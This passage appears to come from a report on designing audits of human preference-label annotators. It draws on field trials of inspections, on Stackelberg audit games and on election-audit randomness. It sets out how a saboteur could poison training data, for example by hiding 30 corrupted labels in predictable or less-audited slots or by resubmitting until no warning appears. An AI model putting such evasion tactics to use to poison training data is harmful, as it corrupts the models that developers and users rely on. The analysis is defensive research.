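Arrests also suggest that drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints. Police caught an average of 1.26 drunk drivers and motorcyclists per checkpoint. Each earlier checkpoint in the area reduced that number by 0.042 where the location was fixed, but by only 0.009 where it rotated. After 20 checkpoints, police at a fixed location would catch about 0.8 fewer people per checkpoint. Accidents had hardly changed, so a police chief who looked only at arrests might wrongly conclude that drunk driving was disappearing.

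The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predictability, because rotating checkpoints also covered three roads instead of one. A driver who always used the third road could meet a rotating checkpoint but never a fixed one. To separate the effects of predictability and coverage, police would have to rotate checkpoints on a published timetable in some areas and on a secret one in others.

Drivers also relied on guesses about roads where they had seen no checkpoints. At the end of the campaign, police held one checkpoint on the second-best road in each area. Where all earlier checkpoints had been on the best road, police caught about 32% fewer drunk drivers than in areas without a campaign, although this estimate is imprecise. Banerjee and colleagues explain this with a model of drivers' beliefs. They estimate that drivers who knew of a campaign initially expected a checkpoint on the second-best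 road about 12% of the time and on the third-best about 6%. In the model, drivers soon return to the third-best road but keep avoiding the second-best, even though police had held no earlier checkpoints there.

More frequent checkpoints didn't backfire here. In areas with rotating checkpoints, night-time accidents fell by about 30% with one checkpoint a week, 31% with two and 46% with three, though the estimates are too noisy to show the exact relationship. One possible reason for the difference from Chile, where vendors could hide their fish, is that drunk drivers have less to learn about passing a breath test because they can't hide having drunk once they reach a checkpoint.

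Banerjee and colleagues also used their model to simulate other policies with a budget of 20 checkpoints per area. The best campaign reduced drunk driving by 67% if the police began it without warning and by 72% if they announced it. After an announcement, drivers know that enforcement has started but not which road the police will be on that night. In a simulation where drivers already knew how the police divided their checkpoints between roads, the best plan put 90% of the checkpoints on the main road. The police still had to keep some on the other two roads, because drivers would otherwise have switched to those roads immediately.

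### Air pollution on a published calendar

Under the federal Clean Air Act, some air-quality monitors in the United States take readings one day in six on a public schedule, so no one has to learn the pattern. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found from satellite data that the air over monitored areas was significantly worse on days without readings than on days with them.

The calendar creates something close to an experiment. A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week equally often, so ordinary differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain the gap. Zou attributes it to polluters briefly cutting emissions on monitored days, especially when pollution is high and a city risks breaking the federal standard. Cities also issue more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments help coordinate the cuts. According to a summary by the American Economic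 Association, the areas with the largest gaps tend to have a lot of wood-product manufacturing and mining.

The six-day calendar is similar to comb sampling in a fixed order. It covers every weekday equally and would give a good estimate of average pollution if nobody reacted to it. But polluters can see from it which five days out of six are unmonitored, so the readings make the air look cleaner than it is.

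Keeping the inspection schedule secret wouldn't help if the people inspected could prevent a reading. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a statistical test for monitors that shut down at strategically convenient times. They applied it to more than 1,300 monitors in the United States and found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Similarly, when checks come before the work, an annotator who can skip any task could skip suspected gold questions.

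### From vendors and drivers to annotators

These studies show that people respond to simple inspection patterns, such as a regular weekday, a single road or a published calendar. If reviews are visible and reviewers never check Friday's batch, the defender should expect annotators to notice. None of the studies tested whether people can detect differences in random audit rates, such as 5% for one group and 10% for another. Kim and colleagues claim that annotators can partly learn which samples or people the defender "tends" to recheck. That claim is mostly about such differences in rates, so the field evidence supports it only indirectly.

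Annotators may get many more chances than vendors to learn the pattern of checks. The average circuit assigned to inspections received 2.5 visits during the month. An annotator who completes 100 labels a day at a 10% audit rate could see ten audits a day if the defender reported every one. However, vendors see every inspector arrive, while annotators learn nothing from rechecks that the defender doesn't report.

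Annotators who talk to each other may also learn faster than the trials' average participants, but the evidence is mixed. In Chile, about 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one hid or froze hake, compared with none further away, so news or habits seem to have spread. In Rajasthan, if drivers had quickly warned each other about a checkpoint, accidents might have dropped sharply in the days just after it, but they didn't. Annotators who share a group chat are probably more like the Chilean vendors.

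An annotator who wants to save time, like a vendor, weighs a small, repeated gain against a penalty, and may work honestly if the expected penalty is high enough. Someone trying to sabotage a model may accept the loss of an account and put far more effort into studying the audits. The trials measured average behaviour, which includes people who had no interest in cheating. If ordinary vendors respond to a timetable, a determined attacker very likely would too. But if ordinary people don't exploit a pattern, as with the careful workers in Checco and colleagues' experiment, a determined attacker still might.

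A dataset's defender has more time to catch an offence than a market or traffic inspector. Inspectors have to catch a vendor with the fish or a driver on the road, because an offence on an uninspected day usually leaves nothing to inspect later. A corrupted label stays in the dataset, so the defender can wait until Monday to choose which of Friday's labels to audit, when the annotator can no longer change them. This advantage lasts only until the labels are used for training. A vendor has to avoid inspectors every market day, but 30 corrupted labels only have to escape the rechecks done before training.

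## Should oversight be designed against an attacker who knows the policy?

People exploit simple inspection patterns, but few attackers will ever know every audit rate. Kim and colleagues nevertheless want developers to plan for one who does. Their argument runs as follows:

1. No real attacker sees the whole audit policy.
2. Attackers can often learn parts of it, such as which samples or annotators the defender tends to recheck.
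3. A policy that holds up when the attacker knows more will probably hold up when the attacker knows less.
4. The defender should therefore plan for a Stackelberg attacker, who knows every audit rate.

Step 1 is easy to accept unless the defender publishes the rates. The evidence for step 2 is good for fixed timetables and rules an attacker can guess. It is weaker for modest differences in rates, which can take hundreds of visible audits to detect. Most of the disagreement is about step 3, which is true if the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid, but can be false otherwise.

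### When the attacker wants to do damage

In a zero-sum game, step 3 holds because a maximin policy already accounts for the most damaging attack. The defender gives up the opportunity to exploit the attacker's ignorance, but Blum and colleagues proved that this opportunity shrinks as the attacker observes more.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a similar rule in cryptography, a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In an audit, the policy corresponds to the cipher and the random draw to the key. Reviewers, engineers and former employees may all know the policy, and replacing it takes work, whereas making a new draw takes almost none. The comparison is imperfect because a long enough key makes guessing hopeless, but an attacker who corrupts one label at random passes a 10% audit nine times in ten, even if the policy and the draw both stay secret.

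### One policy for attackers who watch and attackers who don't

In a general-sum game, a policy designed for an attacker who is watching could be wrong for one who isn't. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* proves that the same policy often suits both. The proof assumes a single attack and compares Stackelberg policies with Nash policies, which are the defender's equilibrium policies when the attacker can't watch:

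1. The Nash policies are exactly those that make the attacker's best expected payoff as small as possible.
2. Suppose a Stackelberg policy left the attacker with more than this minimum. The defender could take a policy that achieves the minimum and drop a few audits, until the attacker's favourite targets were the same as under the Stackelberg policy.
3. Those targets would still have higher audit rates than under the Stackelberg policy, so the defender would do better. But no policy can beat a Stackelberg policy against an attacker who watches, so the supposition in step 2 must be false.

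Step 2 works only if the defender is free to drop audits. Reviewers who can recheck any single label are free to do this, but air marshals aren't, because they have to fly complete tours.

The best policy against an attacker who watches the audits can differ from the Nash policy when audits come in fixed bundles or when there is more than one attack. The paper gives an example of each. In the first, one reviewer must audit either labels 1 and 2 or labels 3 and 4. The defender would much rather have label 1 attacked than label 2, and the attacker never wants to attack labels 3 or 4. If the attacker is watching, the defender audits each bundle half the time, which makes label 1 just attractive enough for the attacker to choose it. If the attacker isn't watching, audits of labels 3 and 4 are wasted, so the Nash policy always audits the first bundle.

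In the other example, the defender has one audit and the attacker strikes two of three targets. An attack on target 1 would be disastrous, and an audit would barely reduce the harm. The Stackelberg policy audits target 1 two-thirds of the time to deter attacks, while the Nash policy never audits it. The table shows the defender's expected payoffs, calculated from the paper's figures on the assumption that an attacker who isn't watching expects the Nash policy.

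| Example | Stackelberg policy, attacker watching | Stackelberg policy, attacker not watching | Nash policy, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bundles | 9.5 | −2.5 | −2 |
| Two strikes | −5 | −12.8 | −12.5 |

In both examples, a defender who plans for a watching attacker gains a lot if the attacker is watching and loses little otherwise. With two strikes, this is the better plan once the chance of being watched exceeds about 4%. These games were built to show that the policies can differ, so the gain may not outweigh the loss by as much in other games. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, in *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability*, include the defender's doubt about being watched in the game, which is the better approach when the two policies differ.

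The Stackelberg and Nash policies rarely disagree when the attacker strikes once. In simulations with ten targets and 1,000 random games per setting, *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* found that the Stackelberg policy failed to be a Nash policy in fewer than 6% of games, even when audits came in bundles. It failed far more often when the attacker struck two or three times. Someone who poisons a dataset has to strike many times, so the theorem doesn't cover the main threat to preference labels. The disagreement matters less if all labels are equally valuable, because auditing them at equal rates is then right whether or not the attacker knows the policy.

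Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't protect the defender against every badly informed attacker. In the earlier example with three equally tempting targets, the Stackelberg policy earns the defender almost 1 against an attacker who knows the rates. It earns only 0.55 against an attacker who can't see the policy and plays the Nash equilibrium, and 0.33 against one who simply picks the first target. The defender does best against the attacker who knows most, so step 3 of Kim and colleagues' argument fails in this game.

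### Does commitment survive a blurred view?

A defender who benefits when the attacker observes its policy needs to know how accurate that observation must be. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover loses its advantage if the other player observes its move with even slight noise.

An and Tambe's payoff table shows how this can happen. Suppose the leader commits to *b*, which should earn 4, and the follower sees the leader's move correctly 99% of the time. A follower who is sure the leader plays *b* will treat any sighting of *a* as an error and answer with *d* anyway. The leader can then switch to *a* and earn 5. The follower can foresee this, so the commitment to *b* isn't credible. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium is the one without commitment, in which the leader earns 3.

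Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that the result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. With small noise, Bagwell's game also has a randomised equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. With the payoffs in the table, the leader plays *a* about 2% of the time in this equilibrium. When the follower sees *a*, the observation is twice as likely to be correct as mistaken, and the follower responds with *c* about half the time. This keeps the leader from playing *a* more often, and the leader averages 3.99, almost the full 4.

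*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) similarly finds that in games with more players, apart from those with special payoffs, at least one outcome of the noiseless game survives small noise. People also seem to cope with noise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 2000) reports an experiment in which people played four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of different quality. It found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

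Making observation costly can undermine commitment as much as noise does. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a little to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's actions were invisible. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. Randomising can help here too. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies a contest in which the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal, and finds a randomised equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

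*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* reads this debate as showing that leaders keep their advantage when they commit to a randomised policy, which an audit policy already is. The worry about costs still applies to silent audits. If annotators can't see audits, they can't check an announced rate of 10%, and a defender who is short of reviewers could save money by auditing less. Annotators who suspect this may not be deterred. Feedback that makes some audits visible helps convince annotators who only want to save time that the audits are happening, but it also helps a saboteur learn the rates. Whether a saboteur believes the announcement hardly matters, because a maximin policy doesn't rely on deterrence.

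### Attackers who misread what they see

The Stackelberg model assumes that the attacker knows the audit rates and calculates the best response to them perfectly. Human attackers may know the rates and still choose badly, which can hurt a defender who relied on them choosing the best response.

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, built an algorithm called COBRA for human opponents. It changes the standard model in two ways:

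- **Near-best choices.** The attacker may strike any target whose expected payoff is within a margin ε of the best. The defender plans for whichever of these targets would hurt most.
- **Anchoring.** People start by assuming that all possibilities are equally likely and are slow to give this up. If the defender has *N* possible lists and uses one of them with probability *x*, the attacker acts as if the probability were α/*N* + (1 − α)*x*. The weight α is 1 for someone who has seen nothing and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates.

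In tests of COBRA, 218 people played 2,960 games. Three pirates guarded eight doors, modelled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport, and each player tried to steal treasure from behind an unguarded door. The games used four sets of payoffs and four levels of observation. The version of COBRA with both changes earned the defender significantly more than existing methods did. The standard algorithm, which the airport was using at the time, sometimes did worse than guarding all doors equally or playing the maximin policy. Anchoring seemed to matter at every level of observation.

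These results count against planning for a perfectly informed and perfectly rational attacker, but exploiting people's mistakes is also risky. In An and Tambe's payoff table, the leader does best against a follower who knows the policy by playing *a* two-thirds of the time, for an average of 4.67. If the follower is anchored with α = 0.5, the leader can play *a* five-sixths of the time and average 4.83, because the follower still perceives two-thirds and plays *d*. But if the follower sees the policy accurately, the follower plays *c* and the leader averages only 2.83, so the leader risks losing almost two points to gain 0.17.

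Allowing for an attacker who may choose any option within ε of the best is safer than assuming the attacker always chooses the best. Pita and colleagues prove that this allowance makes no difference in a zero-sum game, where any mistake by the attacker helps the defender. In other games, a larger ε makes the defender more cautious, until the defender's policy is the maximin policy.

A defender could instead try to learn how a particular group of attackers behaves. *Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* argues that existing models of human attackers fail in repeated games partly because they ignore how attackers adapt after a success or failure. Annotators submit work every day, so they have many chances to adapt.

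In Das and colleagues' example of false claims, a small misjudgement of the audit rate by applicants can sharply reduce the auditor's payoff. Honest claims pay better as soon as the audit rate exceeds 25%. At a rate of 26%, the auditor's payoff is 1.87 if everyone knows the rate. If people believe the rate is 24%, they all claim the larger sum, and the auditor's payoff falls to 0.26. An auditor who used a rate of 35% would still get about 1.82, even if applicants underestimated the rate by almost ten percentage points. The higher rate therefore lowers the payoff by about 0.05 but prevents a loss of about 1.6.

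Das and colleagues also give a reason to keep the audit rates simple enough to understand. They prove that adjusting the rates after seeing how many people made each claim has no advantage over announcing fixed rates in advance, as long as penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than the payments people claim. Their proof assumes that many people see the policy and that no one person's claim affects the totals.

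### Telling people what will be checked

Sometimes the defender gains by revealing even more than the rates. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares setting an exam with deterring speeding. An examiner who keeps the questions secret hopes that students will learn everything, just as police who hide hope that drivers will slow down everywhere. Lazear shows that incentives need to be concentrated when people find the desired behaviour hard. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover.

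The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose careful work on a label takes 10 cents' worth of an annotator's time, a recheck exposes every careless label, and the defender can recheck 100 of 1,000 labels. An annotator who wants to save time works carefully only if the audit rate times the fine for a careless label exceeds 10 cents. The table compares three ways to use the 100 audits: announcing only the 10% rate, announcing exactly which labels will be checked, or announcing a pool of 450 labels and secretly drawing the 100 from it.

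| | Announce only the rate | Announce the 100 labels | Announce a pool of 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful labels if the fine is 50 cents | 0 | 100 | 450 |
| Careful labels if the fine is $2 | 1,000 | 100 | 450 |
| Chance that a saboteur's 30 corrupted labels all pass | 4% | 100% | 100% |

When the fine is small, a 10% audit rate deters nobody, and the defender gets more careful work by telling annotators where to concentrate. Telling them the pool works better than telling them the exact list, because an audit rate of 22% is enough to deter them. The inspectors in Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model faced the same choice when they could stop illegal sales in one market but not in two.

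If the defender discloses the audit policy to motivate lazy annotators, a saboteur can also learn which labels are safe to corrupt. The defender can avoid this conflict by raising the fine until a uniform 10% audit rate deters the lazy annotators too. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never makes their auditor worse off, although the defender in Blocki and colleagues' model incurs a loss for setting heavy fines. A defender who can't raise the fine has to decide which kind of annotator is the greater concern. In most labelling projects, lazy annotators are surely more common than saboteurs, but a single saboteur who gets 30 bad labels past the audit may do more harm.

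### A developer who sees the audit plan

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a regulator who audits an AI developer by measuring several harms caused by its system, such as unfair error rates for different groups. The regulator adds random noise to the published statistics to protect the privacy of the people in the data. It must divide two limited budgets among the harms, one for accuracy and one for following up on what it finds. The developer sees this plan and decides how much effort to spend on reducing each harm.

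The developer minimises its exposure to the audit plus the cost of this effort. A harm's exposure is the amount of the harm that remains, multiplied by its share of follow-up and by a measure of how informative its statistic is. The developer therefore works hardest on the harms that the regulator watches most closely, whether or not they matter most to society.

In one worked example, three harms each start at 1, and the regulator considers the first harm three times as important as either of the others.

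| | Equal attention | More attention to the first harm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of follow-up | 1/3 each | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Share of the accuracy budget | 1/3 each | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Harm left after the developer responds | 0.84 each | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Total, weighted by importance | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Total, unweighted | 2.51 | 2.59 |

The developer moves effort away from the less visible harms, and the unweighted total rises. The regulator still prefers this result because the harm it cares about most has fallen. The gain depends on the developer seeing the plan. If the regulator kept the plan secret and the developer expected equal attention, the weighted total would stay at 4.19.

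Visibility can also make things worse. Burnat and Davidson prove this for two equally large harms, where the developer spends its whole budget and the regulator watches one harm more closely than the other. If the less closely watched harm counts at least as much after weighting by how poorly the audit observes it, the developer's response leaves the regulator worse off than an equal split of effort would. They stress that whether visibility helps or hurts depends on the case. A regulator who announces a plan should therefore focus on the harms it wants the developer to work on, allowing for how the developer will react.

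The algorithm improves the audit plan by trial and error, recalculating the developer's response after each change. In simulations where the harms differed in importance, it scored 13% to 20% better than a plan that divided attention by importance alone. The score combines the remaining harm with how poorly the audit observes it, so it doesn't directly measure harm prevented. The simulated developer also responded perfectly to an announced plan, and nobody has yet tested whether real developers do.

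### What the strong attacker still doesn't know

The Stackelberg assumption, which Kim and colleagues call conservative, is conservative only about the attacker's knowledge of the policy. Pita and colleagues state that attackers who know the policy have "no specific knowledge" of what the police will do on a particular day. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* likewise distinguishes committing to a probability distribution over lists from choosing a list at random and then committing to it, because in the second case an attacker who watches would see the chosen list.

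A defender can design oversight against an attacker who knows the policy and still be exposed if the attacker also learns something about the random draw. Alon and colleagues showed that, at a 10% audit rate, learning one well-chosen fact about the draw removes most of the protection against a single corrupted label.

If the defender models only a single strike, assuming that the attacker knows the policy also gives no reason to prefer one way of drawing the audit list over another, because the attacker's payoff then depends only on the audit rates. Comb sampling in a fixed order and a simple random draw therefore look equally good. But an attacker who learns whether one label is on the list can get all 30 corrupted labels past comb sampling, while the same information barely helps against the random draw.

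It is more useful to assume that the attacker knows the policy and may learn a few facts about the draw than to assume that they always see the whole draw. Randomising has no value against an attacker who sees the whole draw, and any audit that leaves 30 labels unchecked lets the corrupted ones through, so assuming such an attacker wouldn't help the defender choose a policy. If the attacker may learn only a few facts, the defender has to work out which ones could leak, and that depends on who can see the list and when it is drawn.

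## How can audits be designed so that leaks do little harm?

If the defender chooses which labels to recheck only after annotators have submitted them, there is no list to leak while the annotators are working. The defender can wait this long because, as Kim and colleagues point out, someone who poisons feedback has to act first.

### Drawing the list after the work is in

If the defender draws the list after the labels arrive, the attacker in Alon and colleagues' model has no list to ask about, so the chance that all 30 corrupted labels pass stays at 4%.

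This works only if nobody can change a label after the draw. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, discusses how to choose which ballots to check after an election. It advises officials to wait until all results are irrevocably committed before drawing the sample, because anyone who can still alter a count after the draw knows which counts are safe to alter.

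Colorado's election rules require this order. The state runs risk-limiting audits, in which officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the electronic records until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or else count everything by hand. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the timetable:

1. By 2 p.m. on the tenth day after the election, each county uploads its ballot records with a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone edits the file.
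2. On the thirteenth day, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times to produce a random seed.
3. Software uses the seed to select ballots, and the state publishes the list before midnight.

On the Friday after the election, a week before the counties lock their records, the state announces which contests it will audit. Someone able to alter a count would then know which contests to avoid altering, although in most audits the auditors also record the votes for every other contest on the ballots they examine.

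A developer could close each day's batch, store its hash with someone outside the labelling team, and then draw the audits. The batch isn't ready for training until the reviewers finish, and a dishonest annotator keeps earning in the meantime, but daily draws keep both the delay and those earnings small. Drawing a whole week's audits on Monday would save little effort and create a list that could leak for five days.

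The argument for late draws is based more on logic than on experiment, since none of the field trials compared early draws with late ones. Late draws also don't hide the audit rates or the selection rule, and they can't protect gold questions.

### Randomness that nobody can reproduce

A late draw is still predictable if an annotator can work out the seed. If annotators are the only threat, the secure random number generator built into a modern operating system is enough, and it is free. Dice and public lotteries also protect against insiders who control the generator, as Eddie Tipton did.

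Calandrino and colleagues compare two ways of using dice to select items. In the first, officials roll the dice again for each item. Choosing 100 of 1,000 labels this way would take about 105 rolls of three ten-sided dice, including rerolls for duplicate numbers. One crooked die would defeat this method. If an attacker can stop one die from ever landing below five, the draw can never select any of the 125 labels whose digits are all below five. The attacker could hide all 30 corrupted labels among them, even without knowing which digit the die controlled.

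In the second method, which Calandrino and colleagues prefer, each participant rolls five dice ten times in private and seals the 50 digits in an envelope. Officials open the envelopes in public, and a computer combines the digits into a seed for a cryptographically secure generator, whose output nobody can predict without the seed. The result is unpredictable as long as one participant is honest, and anyone can check it by rerunning the calculation. The number of rolls doesn't grow with the number of audits.

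Several US election offices use a simpler combination of dice and software. For its 2025 audit, Colorado rolled 20 ten-sided dice and published the resulting seed (Colorado Department of State, *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election*, 2025). A 20-digit seed has 10^20 possible values, compared with 86,400 for a seed taken from the time of day. Georgia also rolled 20 ten-sided dice to begin a 20-county audit in November 2026 (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026). In Orange County, California, members of the public help roll the dice, and the Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains how observers can reproduce the sample. Texas started its first mandatory risk-limiting audit in November 2026, when state officials said that 16 states already used such audits (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026).

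Brazil used public lotteries to decide which municipalities' spending to audit. According to *O programa de sorteios públicos*, from June 2003 the programme used the lottery system of the Caixa Econômica Federal, a state-owned bank. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil* reports that federal auditors had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities by 2015. Some municipalities were therefore audited more than once, so a mayor who had just been audited couldn't assume that the next few years were safe.

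In *Audit risk and rent extraction*, Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied an experiment in which the government raised the annual audit risk in some municipalities by about 20 percentage points and told the mayors. The share of procurement processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points. The audits deterred corruption even though the mayors knew their audit rate, but the mayors did not know whether the lottery would pick them. The experiment tested the effect of a higher rate and did not compare lotteries with other ways of choosing whom to audit.

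If the seed for label audits is public, anyone with the list of labels and the software can calculate which labels were audited. This is harmless if every label has the same audit rate, but if the rates differ, each published seed gives annotators another complete set of selections from which to infer the policy. Instead of publishing the seed, a developer could let an outside auditor check it.

Besides good random numbers, auditors need a method for turning them into an audit list, such as uniform comb or maximum-entropy sampling, so that one leaked entry reveals little about the others.

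### A minimum rate for every label

A minimum audit rate limits the damage when the rates or the selection rule leak. The defender first gives every label this minimum rate, then assigns the remaining audits where errors seem likely.

Suppose the defender can recheck 100 of 1,000 labels and considers half of the labels risky. A minimum audit rate of 8% for every label uses 80 audits, and the other 20 raise the rate in the risky half to 12%. An attacker with 30 corrupted labels who knows this puts them all in the less-audited half, where the chance that none is caught is 0.92^30, or about 8%.

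With this protection, the defender finds fewer honest mistakes. The table assumes that annotators make mistakes on 20% of the risky labels and 5% of the others.

| Minimum rate | Rate in the risky half | Honest mistakes found | Chance that all 30 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20 | 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 18.5 | 55% |
| 5% | 15% | 16.3 | 21% |
| 8% | 12% | 14 | 8% |
| 10% | 10% | 12.5 | 4% |

Raising the minimum from 2% to 8% removes most of the attacker's advantage, but the defender then misses about a quarter of the mistakes it would otherwise have found. If the mistakes were more concentrated, at 24% and 1%, it would miss about a third. A defender who worries mainly about careless work might accept a minimum of 5%, while one who fears sabotage has good reason to go to 8% or higher.

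The minimum audit rate also limits attackers who try to influence the audit rule. Annotators who plant errors in legal labels to draw audits away from medical ones could lower the medical audit rate to 8%, but no further. However, the minimum works only if the defender draws each label separately instead of rechecking all of an annotator's work at once. It also gives no protection against someone who has seen the list.

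In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik give a theoretical reason for keeping audit rates equal. In their model, people report facts about themselves to an agency, which gives a benefit worth 1 to everyone whose score passes a threshold. Anyone caught lying loses the benefit and pays a fine *c*. At an audit rate *p*, a lie that gets someone past the threshold therefore gains them 1 − (1 + *c*)*p* on average.

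With a fine of 9, lying gains nothing at a 10% audit rate, 0.2 at 8% and 0.8 at 2%. All lies that reach the threshold bring the same benefit, so people choose the one the agency audits least, and the agency does better by moving audits towards it. Estornell and colleagues prove that under the best policy, the agency audits all suspicious reports at the same rate, where a suspicious report is one that could be a lie that changed the outcome. The agency skips reports that can't be profitable lies and always audits those that can't be true.

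For labels, this suggests saving audits by skipping items that nobody could gain from corrupting, instead of lowering the audit rate on items that merely look safe. Items that nobody could gain from corrupting may be hard to identify, and Estornell and colleagues show that the equivalent step in their model is NP-hard in general. When the agency has a fixed number of benefits to give out, they prove only that equal audit rates are approximately optimal.

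### Delaying and withholding feedback

Annotators learn the audit rates from what the defender tells them, so a defender can slow them down by saying less or saying it later. If the defender reports audits only at the end of the month and changes the selection rule at the same time, the annotator learns only last month's rates. If the rule stays the same, the delay only postpones the problem, because the first report gives the annotator a month of observations at once.

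The defender can also choose which audits to report so that the reports reveal nothing about the rule. With rates of 8% and 12%, it could report every audit in the first half and a random two-thirds of those in the second. Annotators would then see a rate of 8% in both halves and still get feedback on 80 of the 100 audits. With rates of 2% and 18%, the defender could report only one in nine second-half audits, leaving annotators with feedback on 20. Penalties would have to follow the same pattern or wait until the end of the project, since a dismissal also reveals that an audit took place.

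Keeping audits and their results secret has drawbacks. Honest annotators don't learn from their mistakes, and someone the reviewers have wrongly judged dishonest can't object. A defender who quietly discards an annotator's labels but lets the annotator continue also pays for useless work. Annotators who only want to save time may stop believing in audits they never see. In Brazil, publicity was part of the deterrent. The Blavatnik School of Government's *How auditing can be directed against corruption* lists the "dramatised" public draws among the features that shaped how officials perceived the programme.

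A developer could get some of the same effect by announcing the total number of audits without saying which labels they covered. The evidence for withholding details is indirect and comes mainly from the calculations of how many audits an observer needs to see, and from Chile, where more frequent inspections may have taught vendors to evade them. No trial described so far varied the feedback while keeping the audits the same.

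### Testing the audit log for patterns

A defender can check how predictable its audits are by playing the attacker against its own records:

1. For every past label, record the intended audit rate, whether an audit took place, and everything an annotator could know, such as the topic, the time of day, the position in the batch and whether the previous label was audited.
2. Train a model on the earlier part of the log to predict which labels the defender audits.
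3. Use the model to choose the later labels that look safest, and compare their actual audit rate with the intended one.
4. Run the same test on simulated logs, drawn correctly from the intended policy, to see how large a gap arises by chance.

Suppose each label should have a 10% chance of being audited, and the later part of the log covers 20,000 labels. The model picks the 2,000 that seem least likely to be audited. If the draws are sound, about 200 of these will have been audited, and chance will rarely shift that number by more than 26. If only 100 were audited, the real rate for these labels is 5%, and an annotator who found the same pattern would have a 21% chance of getting 30 corrupted labels through, instead of 4%.

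This test finds departures from the policy, such as a reviewer who avoids checking the same person twice. A policy with audit rates of 2% and 18% would pass if the defender followed it exactly, even though annotators could exploit it. The defender should also test how well a model can predict the intended rates from features annotators can see.

Another version tests for correlation by giving the model the audit status of one other label on the same list. This should barely change the predictions under a simple random draw, but under comb sampling in a fixed order the model would quickly learn that labels with the same last digit are audited together.

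The defender has a large advantage over an attacker because it sees every audit of every annotator. At 1,000 labels a day, it can distinguish a 5% audit rate from a 10% rate in less than a day. A careful annotator who does 100 labels a day and hears only about faults would need about 150 days.

The test can miss patterns that depend on features outside the log, and it wouldn't detect a predictable seed. The log would also be very useful to an attacker, so few people should have access to it.

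### Warning people that they may face an audit

*To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) extends audit games by letting the defender reveal something on purpose. In its hospital setting, the system raises an alert when, for example, an employee opens the record of someone with the same surname. The system can warn the employee that the access may be investigated and ask whether to proceed. Auditors check some of the alerts at the end of the day.

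Their payoffs for the surname alert show how warnings help. An attacker gains 400 from an access that nobody audits and loses 2,000 if an audit follows. The hospital loses 400 from a missed attack and gains 100 from a caught one. At an audit rate of 10%, the attacker expects to gain 160 and so attacks, and the hospital loses 350 on average.

Now suppose the hospital warns 60% of the people who trigger this alert and uses all its audits on them. One warned access in six leads to an audit, so proceeding after a warning has an expected gain of zero and, by the usual convention, the attacker gives up. In the other 40% of cases, the attacker sees no warning and succeeds. The hospital's average loss falls from 350 to 160 with the same number of audits. In practice, the hospital would warn slightly fewer people so that the attacker clearly prefers to stop.

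Yan and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best warning policy keeps the overall audit rates unchanged and never leaves the defender worse off. They tested it on about 10.75 million record accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which produced roughly 460 alerts a day. When scaring off an honest user did little harm, warnings improved the hospital's expected result by 16% with 30 audits a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. With 30 audits and greater harm from each honest user who gave up, the gain fell to about 3%. The access records were real, but the attacker was simulated and perfectly rational, with payoffs based on an expert's advice.

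An attacker could keep trying until no warning appears. Yan and colleagues argue that someone who withdraws after a warning draws attention to themselves, and they reserve 1% or 5% of the budget for investigating repeated requests.

That defence would be weaker for preference labels, because warnings seem better suited to stopping a single improper act than someone who can try many times. An annotator could enter a corrupted label, correct it if a warning appeared and keep it otherwise. At the warning rates in the surname example, about 75 attempts would produce 30 corrupted labels that are certain to escape audit. The 45 withdrawals might not stand out, because 18.6% of warned users at the hospital gave up, and an honest annotator who reacted the same way would withdraw about 112 of 1,000 labels.

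### A cheap check before the full audit

*The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, AAAI 2026) adds a stage of quick checks before the full audit. The attacker knows the defender's whole plan and attacks one target. The defender then looks for clues, for example by reading documents or interviewing staff, before deciding what to audit fully. A quick check can miss an attack or raise a false alarm, but it finds a clue more often when there has been an attack.

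The full problem is hard to solve, so Liu and Shen concentrate on policies in which each target's audit depends only on its own clue. They prove that it is then optimal to audit every target where the defender finds a clue. The defender also doesn't need to investigate the target it expects the attacker to choose. Quick checks on the other targets let it protect them with fewer full audits and use the audits this saves on the likely target.

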